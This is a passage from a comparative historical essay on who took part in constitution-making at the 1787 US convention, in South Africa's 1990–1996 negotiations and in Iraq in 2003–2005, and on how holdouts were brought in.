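Dougherty and Hitefield found that proposals to strengthen the national government were no more likely to pass after the compromise of 16 July than before it. Many historians have claimed that the compromise made the small states, or even all the states, more willing to support a strong national government. To test this, two graduate students coded every substantive vote, and 168 were identified as votes on proposals that would have strengthened or weakened that government. Two small states became more supportive, but the other small states did not, and the southern states became more willing to weaken it. The compromise may still have been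 necessary, because its main effect may have been to stop the small states from leaving, and comparing the votes of delegates who stayed can't show whether it did.

### What the Lower South got for staying

South Carolina and Georgia, known as the Lower South, depended on slavery even more than the other southern states. About half of their people were slaves, compared with about a third elsewhere in the South.

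The three-fifths clause counted three-fifths of the slaves in each state when allocating seats in the House. Slaves could not vote, so the clause gave more representatives to the free voters in states with many slaves. James Wilson of Pennsylvania and Charles Pinckney of South Carolina proposed it on 11 June, and the convention approved it with little debate. A month later, after northern delegates had reopened the question, William Davie said North Carolina would "never confederate" on worse terms, and five other southerners also threatened to oppose the Constitution. The convention then adopted the clause by six states to two, with two divided. Finkelman (2000), in *Garrison's Constitution*, argues that the South made no important concession in return. The South did accept that slaves would also count towards direct taxes, but Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania doubted that Congress would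 ever be able to collect any.

The dispute over the slave trade was more openly about which states would stay. In August, John Rutledge of South Carolina told the convention that the real question was whether the southern states would be part of the union at all, and Pinckney said that his state would never accept a ban on importing slaves. A committee proposed to stop Congress from banning the trade before 1800. Pinckney's cousin, Charles Cotesworth Pinckney, moved to change the date to 1808, and the convention agreed by seven states to four, with Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Hampshire joining the Lower South. In return, South Carolina's delegates supported letting Congress regulate commerce by a simple majority, which the New England shipping states wanted. Finkelman calls this bargain the "dirty compromise".

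The fugitive slave clause was part of the same bargain. On 28 August, two South Carolinians asked for states to hand over runaways as they would criminals, but withdrew the request after Sherman and Wilson objected. The next day the convention accepted a separate clause requiring the return of runaways, without a recorded vote against it.

Sherman said he disapproved of the slave trade, but that it was better to let the southern states import slaves than to lose those states. He worried much less about delegates who hated the trade, presumably because they would stay either way. Most of the harm from keeping the Lower South in the union fell on slaves, who had no delegates, so the concession seemed small to the people making it.

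It's unclear whether the Lower South would have left. Dickinson doubted it at the time, and Georgia, with Spanish Florida and the Creek nation on its borders, had good reasons to want a strong union. *Analysis of Slavery and the Constitution, Introduction* argues that most southern delegates would have walked out over an attempt to abolish slavery, but that the framers could still have conceded less on the slave trade and on fugitives. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney told South Carolina's legislature that its delegates would have got better terms if they could. That suggests they had reached the limit of what the northerners would accept, but Pinckney had a motive to say this because he was trying to get the Constitution ratified.

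Dougherty and Bakker question whether threats were as effective as this account implies. South Carolina got only 33 per cent of its motions passed, while the other four states that made the most motions each got at least 43 per cent passed. In their analysis, the Lower South mostly won when its position was near the middle of the convention, especially on questions that also involved national power, and mostly lost when its position was extreme. This is a useful corrective, but counting motions gives the slave trade the same weight as a minor change of wording. A state could lose most votes and still bargain well if it won the few it had threatened to leave over.

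They also think absences helped the Lower South. The union had eight northern states and five southern ones, but at the convention the North's lead was only six to five. The recorded votes suggest the absences were not decisive. The extension to 1808 would have passed even with two more votes against it. Three northern states were missing for the vote on the three-fifths clause, but it would have passed even if all three had opposed it. Rhode Island might not have voted to end the slave trade anyway, since its merchants were heavily involved in it.

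### People without a seat

All 55 delegates were white men who owned property, as Exploros' *Who Attended the Constitutional Convention* notes. More than half had a college degree, and 40 had served in the Confederation Congress. Slaves, women and Native nations had no delegates. Most poorer men had none either, because state legislatures appointed the delegates and most states let only men who owned some property or paid taxes vote in legislative elections.

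The Constitution treats Native nations as outside parties, with whom Congress may regulate trade, and leaves "Indians not taxed" out of the population count. It doesn't mention women and leaves voting rules to the states. At the time, only New Jersey let any women vote.

The absence of poorer men may have mattered most for debt. The Constitution forbids states to issue paper money or pass laws that weaken existing contracts, and indebted farmers had been winning both kinds of relief from their legislatures. Farmers at the convention would presumably have opposed these bans, but they would have needed to control about half the delegations to block them, so a few farmers scattered among the delegations would not have been enough.

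### What the roll calls can tell us

In 1913 the historian Charles Beard argued that the Constitution served the economic interests of its writers. Many of them held public securities, the unpaid debts of the Revolutionary War, which would rise in value if a new government could collect taxes. In his account, small farmers and debtors had no one representing them. Robert Brown and Forrest McDonald attacked his evidence in the 1950s. In *Economic Interests and the American Constitution*, McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1984) offered what they called the first rigorous statistical test and presented it as a rehabilitation of Beard. Their *An Economic Model of Voting Behavior over Specific Issues* (1986) linked delegates' votes to whether they owned slaves or represented people who did.

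All such studies are limited because the convention recorded how each state voted, but not how each delegate did. Until 2007, researchers relied on the same 16 roll calls. Heckelman and Dougherty (2007), in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, went back to the original records for these votes and tested the effect of dropping delegates who had been absent. Personal interests still seemed to matter, but the interests of constituents mattered less than earlier studies had claimed.

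*Delegate Positions on All Substantive Roll Calls* (Dougherty and Heckelman 2016) later extended the method to 620 motions. Delegates who proposed a motion or spoke for it are counted as having voted yes, and some other votes are inferred by elimination. For example, Maryland voted yes on one slave trade clause, although Luther Martin said that he had voted no and John Mercer was absent. The other three Maryland delegates must therefore all have voted yes. The dataset contains only 5,121 positions, about a fifth of the votes that the delegates probably cast.

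Gelman (2012), in *Searching for a Silent Majority at the Constitutional Convention of 1787*, found that strong nationalists spoke more than others, so researchers know more about their votes, and the missing votes are not a random sample. Speaking often did not guarantee success. Madison was on the winning side in 44 per cent of the votes he attended, compared with 82 per cent for Georgia's Abraham Baldwin, who spoke fewer than ten times.

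Heckelman and Dougherty (2013), in *A Spatial Analysis of Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention*, used the larger dataset to place delegates on a scale, which ran roughly from defenders of the states to supporters of a strong national government. An earlier version, quoted by Blackman (2011), in *Analyzing the Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention*, found that several things helped to explain a delegate's position:

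- his political experience
- whether he owned slaves or private bank securities
- how far his state had paid what Congress asked of it

Owning public securities made no significant difference to how delegates voted. This is evidence against Beard's most specific claim, but not against the broader idea that their property influenced their votes.

The same work estimates how much attendance mattered. In a close vote, the outcome depends on the middle delegate of the middle state. That state was usually South Carolina or Georgia, depending on whether New York or New Hampshire was present. The middle delegates of South Carolina and Georgia had similar views, so New York's departure and New Hampshire's late arrival probably changed less than many scholars assume.

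Carlsen found that only four outcomes would have changed if delegates had voted as individuals, and that the Senate and three-fifths compromises would have survived. Carlsen and Heckelman (2016), in *State bloc versus individual delegate voting at the constitutional convention*, raised the number to 16 of 398, including a vote on unequal representation in the Senate. Because so many votes are missing, these results depend heavily on the model. Carlsen also assumed that the same people would have attended, but he admits this is unlikely because states with small delegations would have sent more delegates. More than six Anti-Federalists, as opponents of the Constitution became known, had declined to attend, and Carlsen found that the voting rule would have mattered more if six of them had come.

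The legal historian Michael Klarman argues in *The Framers' Coup* (2016) that the delegates were more nationalist and less democratic than the country, partly because likely opponents stayed away, and that they used the opportunity to protect the new government from popular pressure. His argument doesn't require any delegate to have profited personally. The roll-call studies can't really test it, because they compare the delegates with one another, while Klarman compares them with people who weren't there. The ratification debates are better evidence on this question.

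### How the opponents got back in

Rhode Island sent no delegates, but under the Articles it could still have vetoed the new constitution. The convention removed that veto by providing that the constitution would take effect once specially elected conventions in nine states had approved it, though only among the states that ratified. The delegates had in effect replaced the ratifiers Congress had chosen.

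Many of the people who had stayed away from Philadelphia or left early won election to the state ratifying conventions. Henry led the opposition in Virginia, with Mason's help. Yates and Lansing sat in New York's convention, where opponents had won more than two-thirds of the seats.

Supporters of the Constitution didn't have a secure majority in Massachusetts until they agreed to recommend amendments along with ratification. The state convention then approved the text by 187 votes to 168. In June 1788 New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify. Virginia followed by 89 votes to 79 and New York by 30 to 27, both also recommending amendments. By then, opponents in New York could no longer stop the new union and had to choose whether to stay outside it.

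North Carolina's convention declined in August 1788 to ratify the Constitution without a bill of rights and other amendments. The state joined in November 1789, after Congress had proposed amendments. Rhode Island did not ratify until 29 May 1790, when its convention voted 34 to 32 in favor under threat of trade sanctions.

The Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments, took effect in 1791. Gerry and Mason had asked the Philadelphia convention for one in its last week, but no state voted for it. Its later adoption is therefore strong evidence that bringing in more people changed the Constitution's text. The amendments protected individual rights but left alone the national government's power to tax, which many Anti-Federalists had particularly wanted to limit. These opponents of the Constitution had joined the process too late to redesign the government and could only add to what the convention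 had written.

### How long it lasted

The Constitution has been in force since 1789 and has been amended 27 times. Equal representation in the Senate is its best-protected provision, because no amendment may take away a state's equal vote there without that state's consent.

Peace among the states lasted until 1861, when a civil war began that killed at least 620,000 soldiers. South Carolina, which had bargained hardest in 1787, was the first state to secede. There was hardly any peace between the United States and the Native nations. In November 1791 an alliance of Native nations killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle in the Ohio country.

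Historians disagree about what the delegates intended and how far the bargains of 1787 led to the Civil War. Liberty Fund (2022) contrasts David Waldstreicher, who considers the Constitution proslavery in both intention and effect, with Sean Wilentz, who argues that the delegates refused to recognise property in human beings and so left room for later antislavery laws. The three-fifths clause gave slave states extra seats in the House and extra votes for president, and slaveowners held the presidency for 50 of the 72 years before 1860. Amendments needed the approval of three-quarters of the states, so the slave states could block abolition. The bargain may have postponed a war, or it may have made the eventual war larger by letting slavery grow. The number of slaves rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, but nobody can say how a union without South Carolina and Georgia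 would have turned out.

Three amendments after the Civil War abolished slavery, guaranteed citizenship to people born in the country and barred states from denying the vote because of race. Congress required most of the defeated states to ratify the citizenship amendment before they could send members to Congress again. The Constitution has therefore lasted partly because the winners of a war imposed new terms on the losers.

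Compliance has varied by clause. Congress kept the bargain on the slave trade and banned the import of enslaved people from 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. Several northern states passed laws to obstruct the return of fugitive slaves, and South Carolina cited those laws when it seceded. After Reconstruction, southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to evade the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting, until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

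## South Africa, 1990 to 1996

South Africans negotiated the end of white minority rule between 1990 and 1996, during some of the worst political violence in the country's history. Under apartheid, the system of racial segregation that the National Party made law after 1948, Africans could not vote for the national parliament. The government banned the African National Congress (ANC), the largest liberation movement, in 1960, and jailed most of its leaders or drove them abroad. It also set up "homelands", territories that were supposed to become the African population's own states. Four were nominally independent. Mangosuthu Buthelezi led the government of another, KwaZulu. His Inkatha Freedom Party drew most of its support from rural Zulus.

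In 1983 the government tried to widen representation without giving up control. A new constitution created separate chambers of parliament for Indians and for people of mixed race, but none for Africans. Theuns Eloff (2015) recounts in *The importance of process in the South African peace and constitutional negotiations* that resistance grew and the government declared repeated states of emergency. Eloff later ran the secretariat for both rounds of multi-party talks, so he is a well-placed but not detached witness.

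### Bilateral talks and a dispute over the convenor

Intelligence officials secretly met the imprisoned ANC leader Nelson Mandela during the 1980s. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and other organisations, and released Mandela after 27 years in prison. The government and the ANC met in Cape Town in May and in Pretoria in August, when the ANC suspended its armed struggle. Inkatha took no part, although its supporters and the ANC's were killing each other in Natal and in the townships around Johannesburg.

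Widening the talks raised the question of who could call them. In April 1991 De Klerk announced a conference on the violence. The ANC objected because it blamed the security forces for much of the killing and wanted someone independent to issue the invitations. Its suspicions looked more reasonable in July, when a journalist revealed that the government had been secretly funding Inkatha.

Church and business leaders took over organising the talks. They set up working groups with three members each from the government, Inkatha, and the ANC and its allies, plus one religious leader and one business representative. The groups produced the National Peace Accord of September 1991. The Pan Africanist Congress (PAC), a smaller liberation movement, supported its aims but did not sign, and three right-wing white parties stayed away. Violence increased after the signing, but the three main parties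 had worked out an agreement together and could move on to the constitution.

### CODESA

The Convention for a Democratic South Africa, or CODESA, opened near Johannesburg on 20 December 1991. The chief justice and two clergymen convened it, according to the Constitutional Court Trust's *Background to CODESA 1*, so neither of the main parties was formally the host. The nineteen delegations included the ANC, its ally the Communist Party, the National Party, Inkatha, the four "independent" homelands and several small parties, some of which existed only in a homeland or in the parliamentary chambers created in 1983. The government and the National Party sent separate delegations but took identical positions.

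Most of the absentees had chosen to stay away. The PAC and the Azanian People's Organisation, on the left, suspected the ANC of preparing a private deal with the government, while the Conservative Party, on the right, rejected majority rule. Buthelezi stayed away because the organisers refused his demand for a separate delegation for the Zulu king, Goodwill Zwelithini, but he let Inkatha attend. The organisers rejected an application from COSATU, the largest trade union federation, and left the ANC and the Communists to represent its interests.

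The delegates soon agreed on a united, democratic and non-racial state with a bill of rights, but not on who would write the constitution. The ANC wanted an elected assembly to write it, as had the Patriotic Front, a conference of anti-apartheid organisations, according to South African History Online. The National Party wanted the negotiating parties to write it. It had a guaranteed place at the talks but could expect only a minority of seats in an elected body. If there had to be an elected assembly, the National Party wanted approval of the text to require a three-quarters majority, while the ANC proposed two-thirds. The higher threshold would have let just over a quarter of the members block a constitution, instead of just over a third.

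De Klerk also faced white voters who opposed any negotiation. After losing seats to the Conservative Party, he held a whites-only referendum in March 1992, and more than two-thirds voted to continue negotiations. The ANC tacitly supported the referendum, despite its racial franchise, because it needed De Klerk to be able to get his side to accept a settlement.

CODESA's second full session ended in deadlock on 16 May 1992. Eloff thinks the main reasons were political, but he also blames the design of the talks. CODESA had five working groups of almost 80 people each, and no central body in which a party could trade a concession on one subject for one on another. Delegates read out their positions and the newspapers published them, which made it harder to compromise.

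The ANC turned to strikes and marches. On the night of 17 June, armed men from a hostel for Zulu workers killed about 45 people in the township of Boipatong. Mandela accused the government of complicity, and the ANC withdrew from the negotiations.

### The Record of Understanding

For three months the two sides communicated mainly through their chief negotiators, Cyril Ramaphosa of the ANC and Roelf Meyer of the government. On 7 September 1992 soldiers from the Ciskei homeland killed 28 ANC marchers. On 26 September the ANC and the government signed the Record of Understanding.

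The government accepted that an elected body would write the constitution, provided that body had to follow principles agreed in advance. The ANC accepted a transitional government of national unity, in which the National Party would share power after losing the election. Joe Slovo, the Communist leader, helped persuade the ANC by proposing a "sunset clause" that would end power-sharing after a fixed period.

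No other party took part in these talks, and some of the terms were aimed at Inkatha. The two sides agreed to ban the carrying of dangerous weapons in public and to tighten security at hostels where many Inkatha supporters lived. Buthelezi was furious and threatened to leave the negotiations. In October Inkatha formed the Concerned South Africans Group (COSAG) with the white Conservative Party and the leaders of the homelands of Bophuthatswana and Ciskei. Buthelezi later called it "a motley gathering". Its members all wanted strong regional governments and feared that the ANC and the government would go on settling matters without them.

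### The 1993 forum and sufficient consensus

Twenty-six parties, governments and groups of traditional leaders joined the Multi-Party Negotiating Process in April 1993. The Pan Africanist Congress and the Conservative Party now took part. The Azanian People's Organisation and the Afrikaner Weerstandsbeweging (AWB), an armed far-right movement, still refused. In June, the AWB drove an armoured car through the glass front of the building where the talks were being held.

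The organisers had redesigned the talks. Most of the bargaining took place in a Negotiating Council with two delegates and two advisers from each participant. Parties sent written proposals to small committees of experts, mostly lawyers, who looked for compromises before the politicians committed themselves in public. The press could watch the council, and any citizen could write to the committees. Three men, one each from the ANC, the government and Inkatha, settled many disputes informally. The group shrank to two when Inkatha left.

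Women also gained guaranteed places in the negotiations. Very few had been delegates at CODESA, and its Gender Advisory Committee had pressed for more women. Klug (1995), a legal scholar, reports that each party had to include at least one woman among its two representatives on the Negotiating Council. That would make at least half the delegates women, but Eloff's description does not make clear whether the required woman could be an adviser instead of a delegate.

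The interim constitution created a Commission on Gender Equality, which Klug counts as another success for women's claims. Women's organisations and women delegates also resisted traditional leaders' demand to exempt customary law from the guarantee of equality, and the constitution did not include the exemption. The quota probably helped, but women's organisations outside the forum and allies in the ANC had also been campaigning on the same issues.

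Sufficient consensus dated from a preparatory meeting in November 1991. We the People SA (2020) describes how the delegates there agreed to seek consensus and, if they could not reach it, to let the chair decide whether there was enough agreement to continue. The 1993 rules defined sufficient consensus as enough agreement among enough parties "to enable the process to move forward", without setting a percentage or naming any party whose agreement was essential. Before ruling, the chair had to give dissenters a chance to seek a compromise, for example through an adjournment, an expert committee or consultations with their leaders. Dissenters could record an objection or challenge the ruling, but were not supposed to hold up the talks.

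Eloff writes that in practice there was sufficient consensus when the ANC and its allies agreed with the government and its allies. The definition made this almost unavoidable, because the talks could move forward without Inkatha or the PAC but not without the government or the ANC. The government controlled the army and the parliament that would have to enact any agreement, and the ANC had most of the population behind it.

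The rule had a reasonable purpose. Each participant counted equally, whether it represented millions of people or hardly anyone, so a unanimity requirement would have let homeland leaders who had never faced a free national vote block any decision. But the parties that could be outvoted saw the rule as a way for two other parties to decide everything. Negotiators in Belfast later used a version with explicit thresholds.

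Inkatha's main challenge came on 15 June 1993. The council had resolved on 3 June to hold the first non-racial election on 27 April 1994, but had left the matter open for twelve days to win more support. Inkatha proposed postponing any final decision on the date until the council had settled the form of the state and how the constitution would be written. It wanted a federation in place before the election or at the same time. Fifteen participants voted against the motion, eight voted for it and three abstained. The chair ruled that the motion lacked sufficient consensus, so the earlier resolution stood. Inkatha walked out.

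The eight supporters could neither pass their own motion nor reopen the date. Under the 75 per cent threshold that Yemen used for second votes twenty years later, seven objectors out of 26 could have blocked the election date. The order of decisions also mattered, because once the council had adopted the date, any later lack of agreement left it in place.

The KwaZulu government, which had its own delegation, asked the Supreme Court to overturn four rulings on sufficient consensus and to declare the term too vague to apply. Judge Eloff gave the full court's judgment dismissing the case in *Government of the Self Governing Territory of Kwazulu versus M J Mahlangu* (1993). The court held that the parties had made political promises that were "binding in honour only", which it could enforce only if they amounted to a contract. It added that KwaZulu had undermined its own argument by walking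 out, since a party that feels free to leave can hardly claim that everyone is legally bound by the rules. The judges did not decide whether the chairs had followed the procedure correctly, and called the point "at least debatable".

### A constitution in two stages

The dispute about who would write the constitution was also about how much weight each party would have. According to South African History Online, in early 1993 Inkatha and COSAG wanted a conference of existing parties to choose the form of the state. Inkatha was confident that the conference would choose a federation and leave only the drafting to experts. A homeland government would count for as much as the ANC at such a conference, but might have no seats in an elected assembly.

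The planning conference in March showed how little room the parties had for agreement. The Independent reported that Inkatha's delegate asked others not to call his party spoilers, then made federalism a condition for continuing the talks. Slovo replied that if some wanted to hold the process hostage, the rest must proceed "with or without them".

Under the negotiators' plan, the unelected parties in the 1993 forum would write an interim constitution and a list of principles. An elected Constitutional Assembly would then write the final text and pass it by a two-thirds majority. A new Constitutional Court would check that text against the principles. Peace Accords Matrix's *Constitutional Reform* describes the deal of 30 June 1993 as a compromise between COSAG and the two main parties, but Inkatha had left two weeks earlier and did not accept the deal.

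The principles were an upstream constraint, in Elster's sense, and the court could enforce them, whereas Louis XVI had no means of enforcing the constraints he set. They required, among other things, a bill of rights, independent courts and provincial powers not substantially weaker than those in the interim constitution. The white minority and the smaller parties could therefore secure some terms before an election they expected to lose. The ANC could accept the principles because it would have the most influence over everything they left open.

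The forum approved the interim constitution early on 18 November 1993. The old parliament then passed it into law, which satisfied the National Party's demand for legal continuity. Bophuthatswana and Ciskei had withdrawn in October, so the parties that objected most strongly took no part in approving it.

### Bringing in the holdouts

Roughly 14,000 people died in political violence between 1990 and the election, many of them in fighting between supporters of Inkatha and the ANC. By late 1993 the opponents of the settlement had formed the Freedom Alliance, which joined the members of COSAG with the Afrikaner Volksfront, a coalition of far-right white groups. Its members planned to boycott the election. Constand Viljoen, a leader of the Volksfront and former head of the armed forces, could probably have raised thousands of armed men.

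The ANC and the government went on negotiating with the Alliance outside the forum. In early 1994 parliament amended the interim constitution before it had taken effect. The amendments let provinces adopt their own constitutions and gave voters separate ballots for the national and provincial legislatures, which helped parties with regional support. They also created a council to study the idea of an Afrikaner state, or *volkstaat*, and added the last of the 34 principles, which allowed for self-determination by communities with a shared language and culture.

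The Alliance broke up in March. Lucas Mangope, the leader of Bophuthatswana, refused to let his territory take part in the election, and strikes and riots paralysed his government. White militiamen who came to support him left in humiliation after Bophuthatswana's soldiers turned on them. Viljoen then broke with the Volksfront and confirmed that his new party, the Freedom Front, would contest the election. In April it signed an agreement with the ANC and the government to keep discussing a *volkstaat*.

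Inkatha was still refusing to take part in the election in late March, when ANC guards shot Inkatha marchers outside the ANC's headquarters in Johannesburg and the government declared a state of emergency in Natal. Henry Kissinger and Lord Carrington, former foreign ministers of the United States and Britain, arrived in April to mediate, but their mission quickly collapsed. On 19 April, eight days before the main day of voting, Buthelezi agreed to take part. Officials had already printed the ballot papers, so they added Inkatha with a sticker at the bottom.

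In return, the other parties agreed to recognise the Zulu monarchy in the constitution and to submit the remaining disputes to international mediation after the election. A separate deal with the National Party put the land of KwaZulu, about 2.8 million hectares, into a trust with the king as its sole trustee.

Inkatha won 10.5 per cent of the national vote and control of the province of KwaZulu-Natal. It also entered the cabinet because, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Interim Constitution Accord*, any party with at least 20 seats was entitled to posts. The National Party won about a fifth of the vote, received six ministries and made De Klerk one of two deputy presidents. The Freedom Front won nine seats.

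The holdouts gained less on their central demands. Inkatha did not get a federation before the election, and the promised mediation never took place. The Freedom Front got a council that could discuss an Afrikaner state but not create one. The two main parties made fairly small concessions to reduce the risk that an outsider would wreck their deal, and these were enough partly because the holdouts had become weaker. By April the election was going ahead anyway, and Inkatha risked losing its provincial government if it stayed out.

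### The Constitutional Assembly and the court

All 490 members of the new parliament sat as the Constitutional Assembly, chaired by Ramaphosa. The ANC held 312 seats, 15 short of the two-thirds majority it needed to adopt a text alone. Citizens sent nearly two million submissions, though most were signatures on petitions. Inkatha left the assembly in 1995 because the promised international mediation had not taken place. The assembly finished on 8 May 1996, hours before its deadline, and the next day De Klerk announced that the National Party would leave the unity government.

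In September the Constitutional Court refused to approve the text. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Delays S. African Constitution*, the court's chief objection was that the provinces had powers "less than and substantially inferior to" those agreed in 1993. Inkatha officials said that the party might return to the assembly. The assembly revised the text, and the court accepted it in December. It found that the provinces still had less power than under the interim constitution, but not substantially less. The new constitution came into force in February 1997.

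Inkatha had therefore helped win a limited gain for the provinces without taking part in the drafting, because it could object in court and the judges had a standard from 1993 to apply. This is good evidence that binding principles can protect a party with no influence over an elected assembly. But the protection depended on the ANC obeying a new court, which it might not have done over a more important provision.

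### How much did inclusion matter?

The 1993 forum had more participants than CODESA and succeeded where CODESA had failed. Eloff attributes much of the forum's success to its new committees and to a "process alliance" between the ANC and the government, which both wanted a quick election. Adding parties seems to have contributed less than either. The ANC and the government had settled the central questions six months before the 26 participants met, and several participants had left by the time the forum approved the interim constitution.

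The ANC and the National Party could agree on a constitution without Inkatha, but they could hardly have held a peaceful election in Natal without it. Political killings there fell sharply after Inkatha joined the election, though they continued for several years. The drop came so close to the voting that it's hard to say how much of it was due to Inkatha's decision and how much to the end of the campaign.

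De Klerk's decision to lift the ban on the ANC at the start may have been the most important act of inclusion. The constitution of 1983 had given new groups seats in parliament but left out the majority, and a decade of revolt and emergency rule followed. The comparison suggests that inclusion helped, but other conditions had also changed by 1990. The economy was in worse shape, sanctions were hurting, and the fall of the Berlin Wall had reduced the government's fear of communism.

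Neither the government nor the ANC could win by force, and this military stalemate probably explains why they negotiated. It also helps explain whose agreement counted, since the ANC could make the country ungovernable and the PAC could not. It doesn't explain the timing very well, because the stalemate existed both in May 1992, when CODESA collapsed, and in September, when the government and the ANC reached an agreement.

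Leadership has a similar weakness as an explanation. Mandela appealed for calm on television after a white extremist murdered Chris Hani, the Communist Party's leader, in April 1993, and he may have prevented much more killing. Ramaphosa and Meyer trusted each other enough to keep talking when their parties had stopped. But Mandela and De Klerk had also led their sides at CODESA. The months of strikes and massacres that followed may have changed their demands more than their personal qualities did.

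These causes all operated at once, so we cannot tell from one country what would have happened without any one of them. The sequence of events suggests that the two strongest parties had to agree, and then had to offer the armed holdouts enough to keep them from fighting. It gives much less support to the idea that the number of delegations made the difference.

### The settlement in 2025 and 2026

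The constitution is still in force, and South Africa has not returned to political violence on the scale of the early 1990s. When the ANC lost its majority for the first time, in 2024, it accepted the result and formed a coalition with the Democratic Alliance, its main opponent, and several other parties.

South Africans disagree about what the bargain achieved. Critics on the left argue that it gave the majority political power but left most land and wealth with the white minority. Former president Jacob Zuma's party won almost 15 per cent of the vote in 2024 after promising to put parliament above the constitution. Defenders reply that the constitution allows land reform, and that the ANC had thirty years in government to carry it out.

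In 2025 Ramaphosa, by then president, called a National Dialogue about unemployment, poor government, gender-based violence and other problems. The dispute over who should convene it resembled the one in 1991, although it was not meant to be another constitutional negotiation. The Democratic Alliance refused to take part after Ramaphosa dismissed one of its deputy ministers. Daily Maverick's *‘Dialogue cannot be built on haste’* (2025) reports that at least seven organisations withdrew a week before the first convention in August, complaining of haste and government control. They included the foundations named after De Klerk, Archbishop Desmond Tutu, former president Thabo Mbeki and the activist Steve Biko. They said they still supported the dialogue.

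The convention went ahead without them. A steering committee then planned 195 pilot dialogues across 39 sectors of society for June to August 2026, with about 60 per cent of the effort going to local communities, according to *National Dialogue Steering Committee adopts rollout phase framework* from SAnews, the government news agency. On 7 October 2026 Deputy President Paul Mashatile welcomed growing participation, according to SAnews' *National Dialogue gains momentum as South Africans help shape solutions* (2026). That is the convenor's own assessment, and the number of meetings is a poor measure of who came or whether anybody will act on what they said. The committee had already decided to pause the dialogue from September to December to keep it separate from the local elections in November.

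## Iraq, 2003 to 2005

In Iraq an occupying power called the talks, whereas in South Africa the parties had argued over which of them could do so. American and allied troops invaded Iraq in March 2003 and overthrew Saddam Hussein, whose Baath Party had ruled since 1968. The Coalition Provisional Authority, under the American official Paul Bremer, then governed the country until June 2004.

Most Iraqis are Shia Arabs. The Kurds, who are mostly Sunni Muslims but not Arabs, had run their own territory in the north since 1991. Sunni Arabs, usually estimated at 15 to 20 per cent of the population, had traditionally managed the state. *Iraq's Constitutional Process II* (Morrow, 2005) points out that they therefore had the least to gain from an election. Morrow worked with the constitution's drafters in Baghdad for the United States Institute of Peace, so he was close to the events but also had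 a stake in them.

### A council chosen by sect

The Iraqi Governing Council first met on 13 July 2003. According to MEED's *First glimpse of the new face of Iraq* (2003), American and British officials had appointed its 25 members after two months of negotiations, and Bremer could veto its decisions. Al-Bab's *Iraq's Governing Council 2003* lists 13 Shia, five Kurds, five Sunni Arabs, one Christian and one Turkoman. Three of the 25 were women.

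Sunni Arabs held five of the 25 seats on this council, or 20 per cent, which is the top of the usual estimate of their share of the population. But a proportional share of seats is worth much less to a community if somebody else chooses who fills them, and no Sunni Arab electorate or organisation had chosen these five. The core of the council came from opposition groups that had been in exile (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

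MERIP's *The Iraqi Governing Council's Sectarian Hue* (2003) warned that Bremer had made sect and ethnicity the organising principle of government for the first time in Iraq's history. openDemocracy reported that each member of the Governing Council named one person to the first constitutional committee, so the committee had the same balance of groups as the council. In Bremer's defence, any appointed council needed some basis for allocating seats, and one with few Shia or Kurds would have looked like the old regime.

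### De-Baathification

Bremer had already limited who could take part. His first order, in May 2003, dismissed full members of the Baath Party above a certain rank from their public posts and banned them from future ones. By early December he had handed enforcement of the ban to the Governing Council, as the Coalition Provisional Authority's *De-Ba'athification* (2003) records. The council, which included some of the party's oldest enemies, could now decide which former Baathists could return to public life. The interim law of 2004 also barred higher-ranking former Baathists from standing for the assembly that would write the constitution, unless they obtained an exemption.

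The order did not mention Sunni Arabs, and party membership may have been higher in the Shia south, according to the International Crisis Group's *Unmaking Iraq* (2005). But the order probably did more damage to Sunni Arab politics, because Shia and Kurdish parties had survived in exile or in the north, while ambitious Sunni Arabs had mostly made their careers inside the state, where the party controlled promotion. A second order dissolved the army, which removed another group of experienced and well-connected people. Nobody knows how many of those dismissed would have made useful negotiators, or would have agreed to negotiate under an occupation.

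### Sistani's demand for elected drafters

The authority at first expected the Governing Council to draw up a constitution before any national election. In late June 2003 Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the most senior Shia cleric in Iraq, ruled that only elected Iraqis could write the constitution. The council set up a commission to recommend a procedure. Informed Comment's *Drafting of Constitution and Adopting it may take 18 Months or More* (2003) reported that after weeks of consultations and town hall meetings, the commission could not agree on whether to elect or appoint the drafters. It returned the problem to the council.

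On 15 November Bremer and the council announced a new plan. Iraqis would eventually elect the drafters, but local caucuses would first choose a transitional assembly, and the council would write an interim law with the occupation authority. Sistani objected to this too, in a statement of 28 November that Informed Comment (2005) translated. In January 2004 large crowds marched in support of elections, and the authority abandoned the caucuses. The UN envoy Lakhdar Brahimi then persuaded Sistani to tolerate an appointed interim cabinet in return for a promise of elections within six months, according to MERIP.

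Sistani held no office and had no seat in any of these talks, but he was a veto player because the plan could not survive his opposition. His demand for an elected assembly was democratic, and it also suited the largest community. Under Bremer's quotas, Sunni Arabs received a fixed share of seats, but in an elected assembly their share would depend on how many of them voted.

### The interim law and the three-province veto

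The Governing Council signed the interim constitution, the Transitional Administrative Law, in March 2004. Morrow describes the drafting as hasty, secretive and heavily influenced by American interests. Under the law, an elected National Assembly would write a permanent constitution by 15 August 2005, and voters would decide on it by 15 October. The assembly could have another six months if it asked by 1 August. If it missed the deadline, or if voters rejected its text, the assembly would dissolve and Iraqis would elect a new one.

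The draft constitution needed a majority of voters nationwide to pass. It would still fail if two-thirds of the voters in any three of Iraq's eighteen provinces voted against it. The Kurdish parties, who dominated exactly three provinces, had asked for a veto, and the drafters put this version into the law at the last minute. But because the rule applied to any three provinces, Sunni Arabs could use it as well, since they were probably a majority in Anbar, Salahaddin and Ninewa.

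Iraq's minorities had only this veto at the end, whereas South Africa's two-stage design had given minorities principles that a court enforced against the final text.

### The boycott of January 2005

In November 2004 a coalition of mainly Sunni Arab organisations rejected the coming election as illegitimate because it would take place under occupation. The leader of the Muslim Scholars Association predicted fraud. Even the moderate Iraqi Islamic Party, whose leader had sat on the Governing Council, refused to take part. American troops were retaking Fallujah, a Sunni Arab city west of Baghdad, that month. Insurgents threatened to kill people who voted.

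In Anbar, about 2 per cent of voters took part in the provincial election held on the same day. In Ninewa, turnout was 17 per cent, and a Kurdish-led list won 31 of the 41 seats on the provincial council.

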